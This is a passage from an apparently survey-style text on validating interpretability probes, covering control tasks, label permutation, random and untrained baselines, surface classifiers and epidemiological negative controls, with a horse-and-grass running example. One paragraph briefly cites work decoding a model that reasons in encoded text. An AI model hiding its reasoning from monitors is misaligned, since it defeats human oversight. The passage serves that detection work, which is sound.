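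In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used the driving simulator CARLA to render more realistic pairs of street scenes. The scenes in each pair were identical except for whether an object was present, how many there were, where it stood relative to something else, or which way it faced. In all six models, linear probes could detect an object's presence from the middle layers of the vision component onwards, but they found no general direction for orientation. The concepts quickly became harder to detect as the distance to the object increased. Since the pairs were otherwise identical, differences in scenery cannot explain why the probes could detect presence.

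The simulator renders both pictures in each pair, so its general look doesn't distinguish them. But adding a pedestrian to a simulated street may affect the network differently from adding one to a photograph, just as a concept's effect can differ between templates. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite evidence that image networks process synthetic images differently from natural ones, but that evidence concerns images optimised to match a direction, which look much stranger than a simulator's. Testing a direction learned in the simulator on photographs of streets with and without pedestrians would show whether it also works on real images.

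## Shuffled labels, surface baselines and untrained networks

Researchers use several null baselines for probes, whatever kind of negative examples they have. Each baseline replaces one part of the experiment and keeps the rest the same. If the probe does about as well after the replacement, its accuracy did not depend on the replaced part.

| Baseline | Holds fixed | Destroys | Can rule out that |
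|---|---|---|---|
| One random label per word | Activations, word identities | The link between labels and concept | the probe memorised a label for each word |
| Labels shuffled across examples | Activations, training procedure | Every link between labels and inputs | the result is luck, or comes from picking the best layer |
| Random direction | Activations, labels | The fit between direction and labels | almost any direction would do |
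| Untrained network | Inputs, labels, architecture | Everything the network learned | the input and the architecture are enough |
| Surface features only | Inputs, labels | Everything the network computed | length, vocabulary or similar features are enough |

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) started the practice of giving probes a meaningless task. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one random tag, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

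| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units beats the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real tags, and this small gain may have nothing to do with grammar because the larger probe memorises so well. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units helped, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

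Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input, so its higher accuracy may come from words being easier to identify there.

Critics object that the control task differs from the real task in more than meaning. In the real task, *love* can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for the control task therefore simply memorises each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) keeps the control tasks but replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit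 the labels to someone who has the activations. The paper reports that this measure works without tuning the probe for selectivity.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on the control task reflects the probe's own power. Its method, which prompts a language model for the tags instead of training a classifier on the activations, reached 74.5% on random tags, 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, made it the worst probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang assume that the activations hold no information about the random tags, but the activations do encode the word's identity, which determines its tag. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the network represents words very clearly, and not that the probe is too powerful.

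A probe can also have high selectivity without detecting the intended property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. Suppose that 80% of the horse photographs and 10% of the negatives show grass, and that a horse probe detects only grass. As a control task, a researcher could give each place in the photographs a random label. The probe would be 85% accurate on the real labels and about 50% accurate on the random ones, because grass is unrelated to the random labels. Its selectivity would be 35 points, higher than that of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe.

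### Shuffling labels through the whole procedure

Label permutation shuffles the real labels across all the examples. The researcher then repeats every step that led to the reported result, including training the probe, choosing the layer and testing on held-out examples. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + B)

With 100 shuffles, p cannot fall below 1/101, or 0.0099.

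Researchers who report the best of several layers can easily forget to repeat that choice when they shuffle the labels. Suppose a network has 24 layers, none of which carries the concept, and a researcher tests one probe per layer on 100 pictures, half of them positive. Each probe has a 2.8% chance of getting 60 or more right by luck. If the layers' results were independent, the best of the 24 would have a 50% chance of doing so. A researcher who compares the best layer's 60% with shuffled labels in that layer alone will get a p-value of about 2.8% and call the result significant. A fair comparison also takes the best of the 24 layers after each shuffle. Real layers resemble each other, so the correct p-value is between 2.8% and 50%. The permutation test accounts for this resemblance if every layer receives the same shuffled labels.

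Retraining the probe after each shuffle matters too. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tests whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training by training a probe to separate them from reference questions that the model has presumably never seen. Braun ran simulations in which seeing the questions had no effect, using tests that should give false positives in 5% of cases. Resampling the questions without retraining the probe gave false positives in up to 8.7% of cases, while shuffling the labels and retraining gave them in at most 2.5%. Retraining can be fast, because the predictions of ridge regression are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. Once Braun had computed the matrix, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds.

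The researcher also has to keep related examples together when shuffling labels. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) tested networks that read electrical recordings of the brain. One task was distinguishing 36 people with Alzheimer's disease from 29 healthy people, using 13,170 four-second windows. Zare shuffled the diagnoses between people and gave all of a person's windows the same label. The resulting AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.073. Treating the windows as independent would have given a standard deviation of about 0.005, which would have made many chance results look significant. For a probe trained on edited pairs, the equivalent is to keep each pair together and randomly choose which member counts as positive.

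### Why a grass probe passes

Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both the concept and the confound. In the example above, a horse probe that reads only grass has an AUROC of 0.85. With shuffled labels, its AUROC falls to about 0.5 because grass no longer predicts the label. The permutation test therefore shows that the labels are related to something in the activations, but it doesn't identify what.

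In Zare's results, probes on all five networks distinguished recordings from two datasets with an AUROC of 1.000. With shuffled labels, the averages fell to between 0.488 and 0.506. The datasets differ in country, equipment, preprocessing and mix of diagnoses, and Zare does not attribute the result to any one of these. A dementia probe trained on patients from one dataset and healthy people from the other would therefore pass the permutation test, even if it had only learned to distinguish the datasets.

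A restricted shuffle can preserve the confound. If the researcher shuffles labels separately among pictures with grass and pictures without it, 80% of the pictures labelled positive still show grass. A probe trained on these labels learns to recognise grass and reaches an AUROC of about 0.85. This becomes the new null value, and the grass-only probe no longer exceeds it.

The same kind of shuffle can control for token position in text. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from two language models that were reasoning step by step and copied them into runs in which the models had to answer immediately. Their probes predicted which activations would lead to the correct answer, with an average AUROC of 0.84 in one model and 0.80 in the other. The probes might have relied partly on token position,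 since later tokens come after more of the reasoning. Shuffling labels only among tokens at the same position preserves the relationship between position and label, so a probe that beats this null must be using information other than position.

This remedy requires someone to name and measure the confound, and it needs some examples where the confound doesn't match the label. If every horse stands on grass and no negative example shows grass, the restricted shuffle changes nothing, and no probe can beat the null. A probe that does beat the null may still rely partly on grass. For example, Klein's score T + 0.5N has an AUROC of 1, well above 0.85, but it still rises with grass.

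### Random directions and untrained networks

Comparing a probe with random directions tests whether the probe's result comes from having many activations and few examples. Braun requires this comparison for single directions and for random subspaces of 16, 64 and 256 dimensions. TCAV's random-against-random directions have a similar purpose.

A random direction is a weak baseline, however. Suppose a layer has 2,048 activations with equal noise in all directions, and the averages for positive and negative pictures are ten standard deviations apart. A probe along the line between the averages ranks nearly every picture correctly. Along a random direction, the averages are typically only about 10/√2048 ≈ 0.22 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.56. The probe's advantage is the same whether the difference between the averages comes from horses or from grass.

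Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) combine a random baseline with a control task in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They measure how much of a language model's sensitivity to prediction errors falls within the subspace that a probe finds for a concept. A random subspace with k of the layer's d dimensions captures k/d of this sensitivity on average, so they report how far the concept's subspace exceeds that share. They then subtract the same quantity for a probe trained on random word labels, because the random subspace does not correct for the probe memorising words.

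Untrained networks are a stronger baseline, because even random weights pass on much of the input. In Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a probe with a hidden layer identified parts of speech with 97.1% accuracy from a random representation and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer. However, selectivity was 10.8 points higher for ELMo, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identities and more on something ELMo had learned. Equal accuracy on trained and untrained networks is therefore weak evidence that the trained one lacks the concept. Higher accuracy on the trained network doesn't rule out a confound either, because training can make a correlated feature, such as the grass in pictures of horses, easier to read along with the concept itself.

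### What the surface alone can do

A surface baseline is a classifier trained on simple features of the inputs, without using the network's later layers. Braun requires a strong one alongside the random-label task. It combines character sequences, counts such as text length and the share of digits, the network's raw word embeddings, and word probabilities from a different language model. On WikiMIA, a dataset that many researchers use to test whether models recognise their training texts, this classifier reached 86% accuracy. The "seen" texts in WikiMIA are older than the "unseen" ones, so they differ in topic and vocabulary. On two sets of texts from the same collection, its accuracy was between 49% and 52%.

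Braun tried subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's and treating the difference as a measure of knowledge, but rejected this method. Adding surface features can make a useless probe look better, because a surface classifier with more features but the same number of examples has more to estimate and can become less accurate on new texts. In simulations without any real effect, its accuracy fell from 65% with 96 features to 57% with 1,200, and false positives rose from 3% to 99%.

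Braun's replacement uses the way accuracy changes from layer to layer. It takes a weighted sum of the layers' accuracies, with weights that sum to zero, so subtracting the same surface baseline from every layer has no effect. But surface differences can also become easier or harder to read in later layers. To correct for this, Braun splits part of the reference set into two groups that differ in surface features about as much as the suspect and reference texts do. Neither group contains suspect texts, so any pattern across the layers comes from surface features. Braun subtracts this placebo pattern from the pattern for the suspect and reference texts. For WikiMIA, the placebo accuracy varied by 13 to 29 points across layers, so assuming it was constant would have been badly wrong.

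Braun then applied the corrected test to a model whose developers had deliberately inserted test questions into its training data. The developers had chosen these questions at random from a larger file, and the surface classifier could barely distinguish them from the rest (51% to 52%). Braun ran four tests, for questions inserted 7 or 50 times and for short or full texts. One gave p = 0.0075, oddly for questions inserted 7 times rather than 50. But the placebo correction depended on a random split, and over eight splits it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the shuffled-label results did. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun reports no detection. A significance test that subtracts a baseline from a probe's score needs to include the baseline's uncertainty.

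The surface classifier is most useful before any probing. If text length or a picture's average colour already separates the positives from the negatives, the researcher should look for better negatives. High surface accuracy shows that the probe could have reached its accuracy using those features, but not that it did. If surface accuracy is low, that rules out only the features tested.

### Four controls on clinical recordings

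Zare combined several of these baselines to test whether networks pretrained on large collections of brain recordings carry over what they learned to medical tasks. The four controls are stronger hand-designed features, untrained copies of the network, shuffled labels, and further training on scrambled diagnoses. Zare credits a network's advantage to pretraining only if the network beats the best hand-designed features, the uncertainty interval excludes zero, the pretraining data did not overlap with the test data, and the network beats its untrained copy and the shuffled labels.

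None of the six tasks met all these conditions. On Korean recordings of people with normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia, simple features such as the strength of different brain rhythms reached an AUROC of 0.734, while the five networks scored between 0.527 and 0.677. One of the networks, REVE, did worse with its learned weights (0.570) than with random ones (0.667).

REVE came closest on seizure detection. It scored 0.793, compared with 0.691 for its untrained copies and 0.502 for shuffled labels. With only those two controls, it would have appeared to succeed. But its lead over the best hand-designed features was 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 11.2, which includes zero. The preprocessing had also removed the signal's absolute strength, which may be informative about seizures, so the hand-designed features could not use it.

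The scrambled-diagnosis control was less informative. Further training gave almost identical results with correct and scrambled diagnoses (0.8397 and 0.8392), but the training schedules differed, and Zare does not treat the comparison as a test of the labels. Zare also set the four conditions after running the analyses, so they are better read as a proposal for later studies than as a test fixed in advance.

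### Rejecting every null is not enough

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines what remains uncertain after a method has rejected all its null candidates. It classifies nulls by what they preserve and destroy. For example, a random direction preserves little more than the number of dimensions, while shuffling the pairing between two sets of activations preserves the statistics of each set. It argues against pooling such nulls into a single pass rate, because a method that rejects the easy ones may still accept the hard ones.

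Its main experiment for concept research uses sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations down into many features, few of them active at once. Researchers often name a feature after whatever its activity correlates with. Here, each feature was named after the next token whose frequency increased by the largest factor when the feature was active. A feature counted as "enriched" if that token was more than four times as common as usual. The test rejected all 16 nulls, four in each of four setups with small language models: a random direction, a scrambled feature, a noisy copy of a real feature and a feature that was almost never active.

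The next test was to remove each enriched feature from the activations and check whether the model became worse at predicting the named token in particular. This happened for 45% of 405 features, but for only 0.5% of control features with similar activity and different names. Enrichment is therefore informative, but more than half of the enriched features failed this test.

Flaws in the removal test may explain some of those failures. To check, the researchers removed directions that should have affected the named token. In two of the four setups, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the enriched features. In the other two, removing the directions often had the wrong effect, so the test's sensitivity there is unknown. Another intervention, which activated a feature where it was normally inactive, supported 65% of the features, and 30% failed both tests. The 16 nulls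 had also been easy to reject. None scored above 1.2 against a threshold of 4, while the real features used to make the noisy copies scored between 137 and 187.

The researchers could not test 191 of the 600 features they selected because the features' names were too rare in the text reserved for the removal test. Of these, 118 had the same name, the token "send" from the surname Townsend. In the text used for naming the features, every occurrence of this token came from a single article, so the features may respond to the name or to whatever else the article is about. Testing them on passages from the same article in which the name does not come next could distinguish these explanations, which a random direction cannot do.

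## Epidemiology's negative controls applied to a probe

Passages that share an article's topic but lack the name would be a negative control in the epidemiologist's sense. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularized the term in epidemiology in 2010, inspired by laboratory scientists. Bots and colleagues describe how, besides leaving out the key ingredient, laboratory scientists also inactivate it (for example by heating an enzyme until it stops working) or look for an effect it could not produce.

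### Replacing the outcome or the exposure

Epidemiologists can replace the outcome with a negative-control outcome, which the exposure cannot affect, or replace the exposure with a negative-control exposure, which cannot affect the outcome. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* gives an example of each from research on air pollution and deaths. Yesterday's deaths are a negative-control outcome for today's pollution, and tomorrow's pollution is a negative-control exposure for today's deaths, because pollution cannot cause earlier deaths. An association in either pair must have another explanation, such as a spell of hot weather.

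A control must share the bias. Lipsitch and colleagues call such a control U-comparable, meaning that it shares U, the unmeasured common causes of an exposure and an outcome. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) explains that when the overlap in common causes is complete, the exposure and the real outcome have common causes if and only if the exposure and the control outcome do. If the overlap is only partial, the control can miss a common cause.

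### Influenza vaccines and multiple sclerosis

The best-known example is *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006), which followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years. During the influenza season, vaccinated people had 0.56 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people, which on its own would suggest strong protection. The ratio was even lower before the season, at 0.39, when there was little influenza to prevent, and it was 0.74 after the season. For hospital stays for pneumonia or influenza, the ratios were 0.72 before the season, 0.82 during it and 0.95 after it.

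The vaccine also appeared to protect against injuries. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* explains that injury was chosen as a control outcome because a vaccine has no plausible effect on injury or trauma. General health is the likely common cause, since healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated and less likely to die or fall.

Adjusting for recorded diagnoses did not help; it moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* also found, in about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, that the vaccine seemed most effective before the season and that adjustment raised its apparent effectiveness. A researcher who saw only the adjusted in-season figures would have had no reason to suspect them.

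*Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* recounts that some epidemiologists disputed the control, arguing that some influenza circulates outside the official season and can affect mortality for months after the illness. The off-season ratios might then partly reflect real protection. In reply, the review cites a study of the same database in which the off-season effect disappeared under a different design that imitates random assignment to vaccination. Circulating influenza would also not easily explain why the apparent protection was greatest before the season.

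The figures also show why one cannot simply subtract the bias that a control reveals. Dividing the in-season ratio by the pre-season one gives 0.56/0.39 = 1.44, as if vaccination raised the risk of death by 44%. Dividing by the post-season ratio gives 0.76, a reduction of 24%. The bias evidently weakened over the months, so neither the pre-season nor the post-season ratio gives its size during the season. Penning de Vries and Groenwold warn that the bias in a control and the bias in the main result may differ in size or even direction.

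Schuemie's *Method Validity* describes a study that used negative-control exposures instead. In 2008, Zaadstra and colleagues looked for links between childhood diseases and later multiple sclerosis (MS). They also asked about a broken arm, concussion and tonsillectomy, which they did not believe to cause MS. These were called "probe variables", a term unrelated to concept probes. Two of the three were significantly associated with MS. People with a serious illness may search their memories harder than healthy people do, which would inflate the links with childhood diseases too.

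Concussion, one of these items, may be relevant to MS after all. Montgomery, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Concussion is associated with multiple sclerosis if it occurs before infectious mononucleosis*, treat concussion in adolescence as a risk factor for MS. They studied 37,432 Swedes who had had infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever) as teenagers, 174 of whom later developed MS. Concussion before the infection was associated with 2.23 times the rate of MS. Concussion after it showed no association, though the two results did not differ significantly. If concussion does contribute to MS, it was a poor negative control in 2008. (Montgomery and colleagues don't discuss that study, so this connection is an inference.) The 2008 warning still holds, because two of the three controls were positive and concussion can account for only one of them.

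### The parts of a probe study

A study of a horse probe has the same roles. This mapping and the controls based on it below are extrapolations from epidemiology, not published results.

| Role | Vaccine study | Horse probe |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Vaccination | A horse in the picture |
| Outcome | Death during the influenza season | Score of the horse probe |
| Unmeasured common cause | General health | The setting, such as a field or a street |
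| Negative-control outcome | Death before the season, injuries | Score of a tractor probe built the same way |
| Negative-control exposure | None | A hay bale in a picture without a horse |

The setting is a common cause of the horse's presence and the probe's score. A picture taken in a field is more likely to contain a horse, and it is also more likely to contain grass, which raises the score if the probe relies on grass. In the additive model with perpendicular horse and grass vectors, random negatives gave the direction a + 0.7b. On new pictures with grass behind 80% of the horses and in 10% of the rest, the average score is 1.49 higher with a horse than without. The horse contributes 1, and the grass contributes 0.49, which is its weight of 0.7 times the 0.7 difference in how often it appears.

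In a vaccine study, death is an outcome that doesn't depend on the researcher, and the bias lies in the comparison between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. With a probe, the outcome itself is biased, because the researcher built the score from pictures in which horses and fields tended to appear together. If the researcher tests the probe on pictures in which grass is equally common with and without horses, the scores for the two groups differ by exactly 1, which shows no sign of bias even though the score still rises with grass. A negative control for a probe therefore has to let the setting vary.

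The two kinds of control also take different amounts of work. Bots and colleagues point out that case-control studies choose people by their outcome, so a negative-control outcome requires new groups of people, whereas a negative-control exposure can use the people already in the study. Probe researchers choose pictures by whether they show the concept, so the negative-control outcome is easier for them. Running a tractor probe on the existing horse pictures takes minutes, while the hay-bale comparison, a negative-control exposure, needs new pictures or new labels. However, the tractor probe tests the method for building probes, and its result applies to the horse probe only if both were trained on similar pictures.

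### One control for each laboratory strategy

The researcher leaves out the ingredient by removing the object and keeping the scene. In the example above, horse photographs with the horse removed still score 0.49 higher than ordinary negatives, so a third of the original difference remains when no horse is visible. The removal has to include the shadow, the reins and any other cue the network could use to detect a horse. The comparison pictures need a placebo edit of similar size. Photographs of empty meadows and streets need no editing, but they resemble the horse pictures less closely.

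Inactivating the ingredient means keeping its material but destroying what makes it the concept. A program could cut the area inside the horse's outline into small squares and shuffle them, which keeps the colours, fine texture and position but destroys the shape. The squares must be small enough that people cannot recognise a head or a leg. The same program should shuffle an equally large area of another object in the comparison pictures. If the score stays high for the shuffled horses, the probe may be responding to brown hair. Whether that is a fault depends on whether hair belongs to the concept, as with stripes and zebras.

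In text, a researcher can keep a word that usually signals the concept but use it in a different sense. A probe for negative opinions, for example, should not respond to "terrible" in a neutral account of Ivan the Terrible. If its score rises there as much as it does for "a terrible meal", the probe is detecting the word rather than the opinion.

Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A horse that first appears in the tenth sentence cannot affect the activations in the fifth, much as pollution cannot cause deaths on the day before it occurs. As a negative control, a researcher can take texts that mention a horse late and texts that never do, and compare the probe's scores at positions before the first mention.

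### Reading a signal that comes too early

Suppose the early positions do score higher in texts that later mention a horse. The probe may be detecting a rural topic, but the model may also have already inferred the horse. Most readers would be thinking of a horse after "She tightened the girth and put one foot in the stirrup", so a probe that responds there could be detecting the concept it is supposed to detect.

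The control is informative only if the two sets of texts have different openings, because identical openings produce identical activations and therefore a difference of zero for any probe, however contaminated. But different openings may contain evidence of the horse. A better control uses openings that separate the rural setting from the evidence of a horse. For example, in one opening a farmer looks over a pasture that has stood empty since the last animals were sold, and in another a mounted police officer waits at a city crossing. The probe should respond to the officer if it detects inferred horses, and to the pasture if it detects rural settings.

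Plotting the probe's score against the distance from a mention of the concept gives more detail than a single comparison. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) did this for a model that reasoned in encoded text. It built a probe for a person or a state from the activations at the end of a short text, such as the name "Sally Ride". In the middle layers, the similarity between the probe and the model's activations peaked around encoded mentions of the concept, compared with a random control. A contaminated probe could also show a peak, but its score would already be raised long before the first mention. Only positions before that mention can serve as a negative control, because the model can legitimately still represent the concept at later ones.

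Nearby words are another source of early signals. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) examined whether a model's activations reveal its choice between walking and driving before it states the choice. Of 110 readings taken during deliberation, 89 had both "walk" and "drive" within 25 tokens, so nearby vocabulary did not favour either answer. Where only "walk" was nearby, 12 of 13 readings gave "walk". Where only "drive" was nearby, 3 of 6 leaned towards "drive". The paper concludes that nearby words cannot account for the signal as a whole, but that individual readings with only one of the words nearby cannot be interpreted. It compares whole responses instead of single readings because the five readings from each response are not independent.

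Brain researchers have a similar problem. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, to predict brain activity in people listening to a story. The embeddings predicted activity up to a second before the word began, which could mean that the brain anticipates the word. The effect persisted after the researchers removed correlations between neighbouring embeddings, and after they removed repeated word pairs. But the patterns before the word did not match those during the processing of the word, so the study concludes that the early signal does not reflect anticipation.

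A probe researcher could make the same comparison by training a second probe on positions before the first mention of a horse and testing it at the mention. If the second probe fails there, the early signal probably doesn't represent an inferred horse. Success wouldn't settle the question, because a rural topic could help the probe at both positions.

### Calibration against many controls

A single negative control shows whether one suspected bias is present. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, used dozens of negative controls to estimate how large the bias in a type of study tends to be. In one example, they tested whether sertraline, an antidepressant, causes bleeding in the upper digestive tract. A case-control analysis of American medical records gave an odds ratio of 2.2 with p < 0.001. They then ran the same analysis on 46 drugs that are not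 believed to cause such bleeding. If the method had no bias, about 5% of these drugs should have given significant results, but 33 of them (72%) did, and all 33 appeared to be harmful.

Their method treats the estimate for each control as a bias plus random error. The biases follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the random error has the standard error τ that the analysis reports for that control. Since the true effect of every control is zero, the researchers can find the μ and σ that make the observed estimates most probable. This fitted distribution replaces the usual assumption that the bias is zero. A new estimate is then judged by

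z = (estimate − μ) / √(σ² + τ²)

For the case-control analysis, μ was 0.90 and σ was 0.35 on a log scale. A harmless drug would therefore typically show an odds ratio of e^0.90, or about 2.5, higher than sertraline's 2.2. The calibrated p-value for sertraline was 0.71. Leaving out six drugs with an obvious link to bleeding, such as ulcer medicines, lowered μ only to 0.76.

The average bias can also be close to zero while individual results are badly wrong. In a cohort study of liver injury, μ was −0.05 but σ was 0.54, and half of the 34 controls were significant, with some drugs appearing harmful and others protective. The tuberculosis drug isoniazid had an odds ratio of 4.0, large enough to give a calibrated p-value of 0.01 despite this spread.

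Now suppose that a horse probe's score is 0.30 standard deviations higher in pictures with a horse than in pictures without one, with a standard error of 0.05. Ordinary testing gives z = 6. The researcher then makes 50 comparisons in which no picture shows a horse. One compares pictures with and without hay bales, another does the same for tractors, and so on. The fitted bias has a mean of 0.18 and a spread of 0.08, so

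z = (0.30 − 0.18) / √(0.08² + 0.05²) = 0.12 / 0.094 ≈ 1.3

The p-value is about 0.2. More test pictures would not make the result significant, because they shrink only τ. Even with unlimited pictures, z would rise to at most 0.12/0.08 = 1.5.

The spread σ must be the spread of the underlying biases, not of the 50 estimates. If each control also has a standard error of 0.05, the estimates have a spread of 0.094. Using that figure in the formula would count the random error twice.

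Testing random directions on the same horse pictures gives a very different null from the negative controls, which keep the probe and change the comparison. A random direction is as likely to point away from grass as towards it, so the difference averages zero across random directions. In the earlier example of a layer with 2,048 activations, a difference of 0.30 would shrink to about 0.30/√2048 ≈ 0.007 along a typical random direction.

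| Null for the estimate of 0.30 | Mean | Spread | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias assumed | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Random directions | 0 | 0.007 | 5.9 |
| 50 comparisons without horses | 0.18 | 0.08 | 1.3 |

Schuemie and colleagues similarly argue that in studies of drugs and diets, a completely random variable, such as the last digit of someone's postal code, is a poor negative control because it has no bias. For a study of one food, other foods are better controls.

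### Which controls belong in the set

Schuemie aims for 50 to 100 controls, which should ideally be independent, so "ingrown nail" and "ingrown nail of foot" should not both be in the set. Similarly, 50 kinds of farm equipment photographed in the same few fields would count as far fewer than 50 controls for a horse probe.

Epidemiologists disagree about whether each control must also be U-comparable. Schuemie argues that nobody can know all the common causes, and that even if someone did, a control with exactly the same ones would probably not exist. Schuemie argues instead that a large, varied set of controls should represent many kinds of bias, including the one in the main result. Bots and colleagues reply that this assumption cannot be verified either, and cite evidence that calibration works best when the controls share the main result's bias.

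Suppose that in the horse example, 40 of the 50 comparisons involve kitchens and offices and have no bias, while the other 10 have the bias described above. The mean of the whole set then falls to 0.036 with a spread of 0.08, and z for the horse result rises from 1.3 to 2.8, which is significant, even though the probe has not changed. A researcher could make almost any probe pass by adding irrelevant controls, or make a sound probe fail by choosing only donkeys and ponies. Probe researchers can look at their pictures and see which controls share the suspected setting, so they have less reason than drug researchers to give up on U-comparability.

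Calibration is also less informative for a probe than for a drug. It tests whether there is any effect beyond the bias, which is what a drug researcher wants to know. A horse probe usually has such an effect. If the difference were 1.5 instead of 0.30, z would be about 14, but the score would still rise by an average of 0.18 in comparisons without a horse. To judge whether the probe isolates horses, researchers therefore need to look at μ and σ as well as the calibrated p-value.

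### When a negative control misleads

A control can fail even when the probe is sound. Penning de Vries and Groenwold note that measurement error or how people entered a study can produce an association without any unmeasured common cause. For the horse probe, a few of the "empty" meadows may contain a small horse near the horizon, or an editing program may have left part of a tail. Researchers can address this by inspecting the highest-scoring pictures and using controls with different weaknesses. For example, they could use both unedited meadows, which may contain an overlooked horse but no editing traces, and scenes with the horse carefully edited out, where the reverse is true.

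An unsound probe can also pass a control, because two biases may cancel out. Horse photographs usually have a large subject in the middle, so the probe may have learned to respond to that as well as to grass. If the grass in an empty meadow raises its score by 0.2 and the lack of a large subject lowers it by 0.2, the meadow scores the same as an ordinary negative. Comparing empty meadows with empty streets would reveal the effect of the grass, since neither has a large subject.

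Small samples are a more ordinary reason for a null result. With 50 empty meadows and 50 empty streets, the standard error of the difference is √(2/50) = 0.2 standard deviations. A real bias of 0.3 standard deviations would then reach significance only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 175 pictures in each set.

Even a large study cannot prove that the bias is exactly zero, and Penning de Vries and Groenwold add that a small bias in the control may accompany a large one in the main result. Suppose that grass appears in 24% of pictures with hay bales and 10% of those without, a gap of 14 points. The same gap between the horse pictures and their negatives is 70 points, so a bias of 0.1 in the hay-bale comparison corresponds to 0.5 in the main one. Probe researchers have an advantage over epidemiologists because they can count the grass and rescale the result,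 but they can do this only for features of the setting that someone has identified.

A statistically significant result on a negative control doesn't always invalidate a probe. With enough pictures, even a bias of 0.02 becomes significant, but it would hardly matter to someone using the probe to search a photo library.

A null result also applies only to the bias and layer tested. Klein calls passing such checks "necessary evidence, not construct validity", meaning that a probe can pass them without measuring the concept it is named after.

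### What to fix in advance

These ambiguities make it easy to choose a convenient interpretation after seeing the results. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers with negative controls, of which 43.5% did not name the type of bias the control was meant to detect and only 4.3% explained why the control should share that bias. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding on several points before the analysis. A plan for the horse probe could contain the following.

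- **Suspected bias and its direction.** Fields raise the score.
- **Controls, with reasons.** Empty meadows against empty streets, from the same albums as the horse pictures, because both sets vary in setting and neither shows a horse.
- **What counts as null.** A difference whose 90% confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2 standard deviations.
- **Sample size.** About 430 pictures in each set, which gives an 80% chance of meeting that criterion if the true difference is zero. A limit of 0.1 would take about 1,700.
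- **Order of trust.** Which control takes priority if they disagree.

The last item is needed because averaging the controls can hide failures. If the meadow control gives +0.3 and a control with stables gives −0.3, the average is zero even though the probe has failed both. Bots and colleagues mention ranking the controls beforehand by how well they meet the assumptions, but say the best way to combine several controls remains unclear.

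The plan should also include a positive control. The researcher can build a bad probe from pictures with grass in every positive example and no negative one, then run the same comparison on it. If the comparison does not reveal the problem, a null result for the real probe means little. A mildly contaminated probe is a harder and more useful test.

*CleanScore* (2026), which tests whether language models have seen benchmark questions in advance, shows how such a check can limit what researchers conclude. It deliberately leaked questions to a model through further training, with a preregistered requirement that the leak raise accuracy on the leaked wording by at least 5 points more than on the control questions. In one study the difference was −22 points, so the leak had not worked as intended, and the paper draws no conclusions from that study's other measurements. In another study, the further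 training lowered the model's general accuracy by nine points, but comparisons on questions that had never leaked showed no significant change, with p-values from 0.27 to 1.00. One of these differences was exactly zero, which the paper attributes partly to luck. It claims only that the general damage produced no detectable change on the unleaked questions.

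## Measuring and reducing reliance on a named confound

Once a researcher has named a confound, such as grass for a horse probe, they can measure how much the probe relies on it and try to reduce that reliance. Accuracy does not measure this reliance. Klein's scores T and T + αN both have an AUROC of 1, but only the second responds to the confound N. Klein then measured how much real probes of equal accuracy differ in their response to the confound.

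### Seventy probes for each confound

Klein used four pairs of concept and confound. In the restaurant reviews from *CEBaB*, the concept is the opinion of the service and the confound is the opinion of the food. In short biographies, the concept is whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse, and the confound is gender. In Amazon product reviews, the concept is a negative opinion, and Klein separately tested negation words such as "not" and first-person words such as "I" as confounds.

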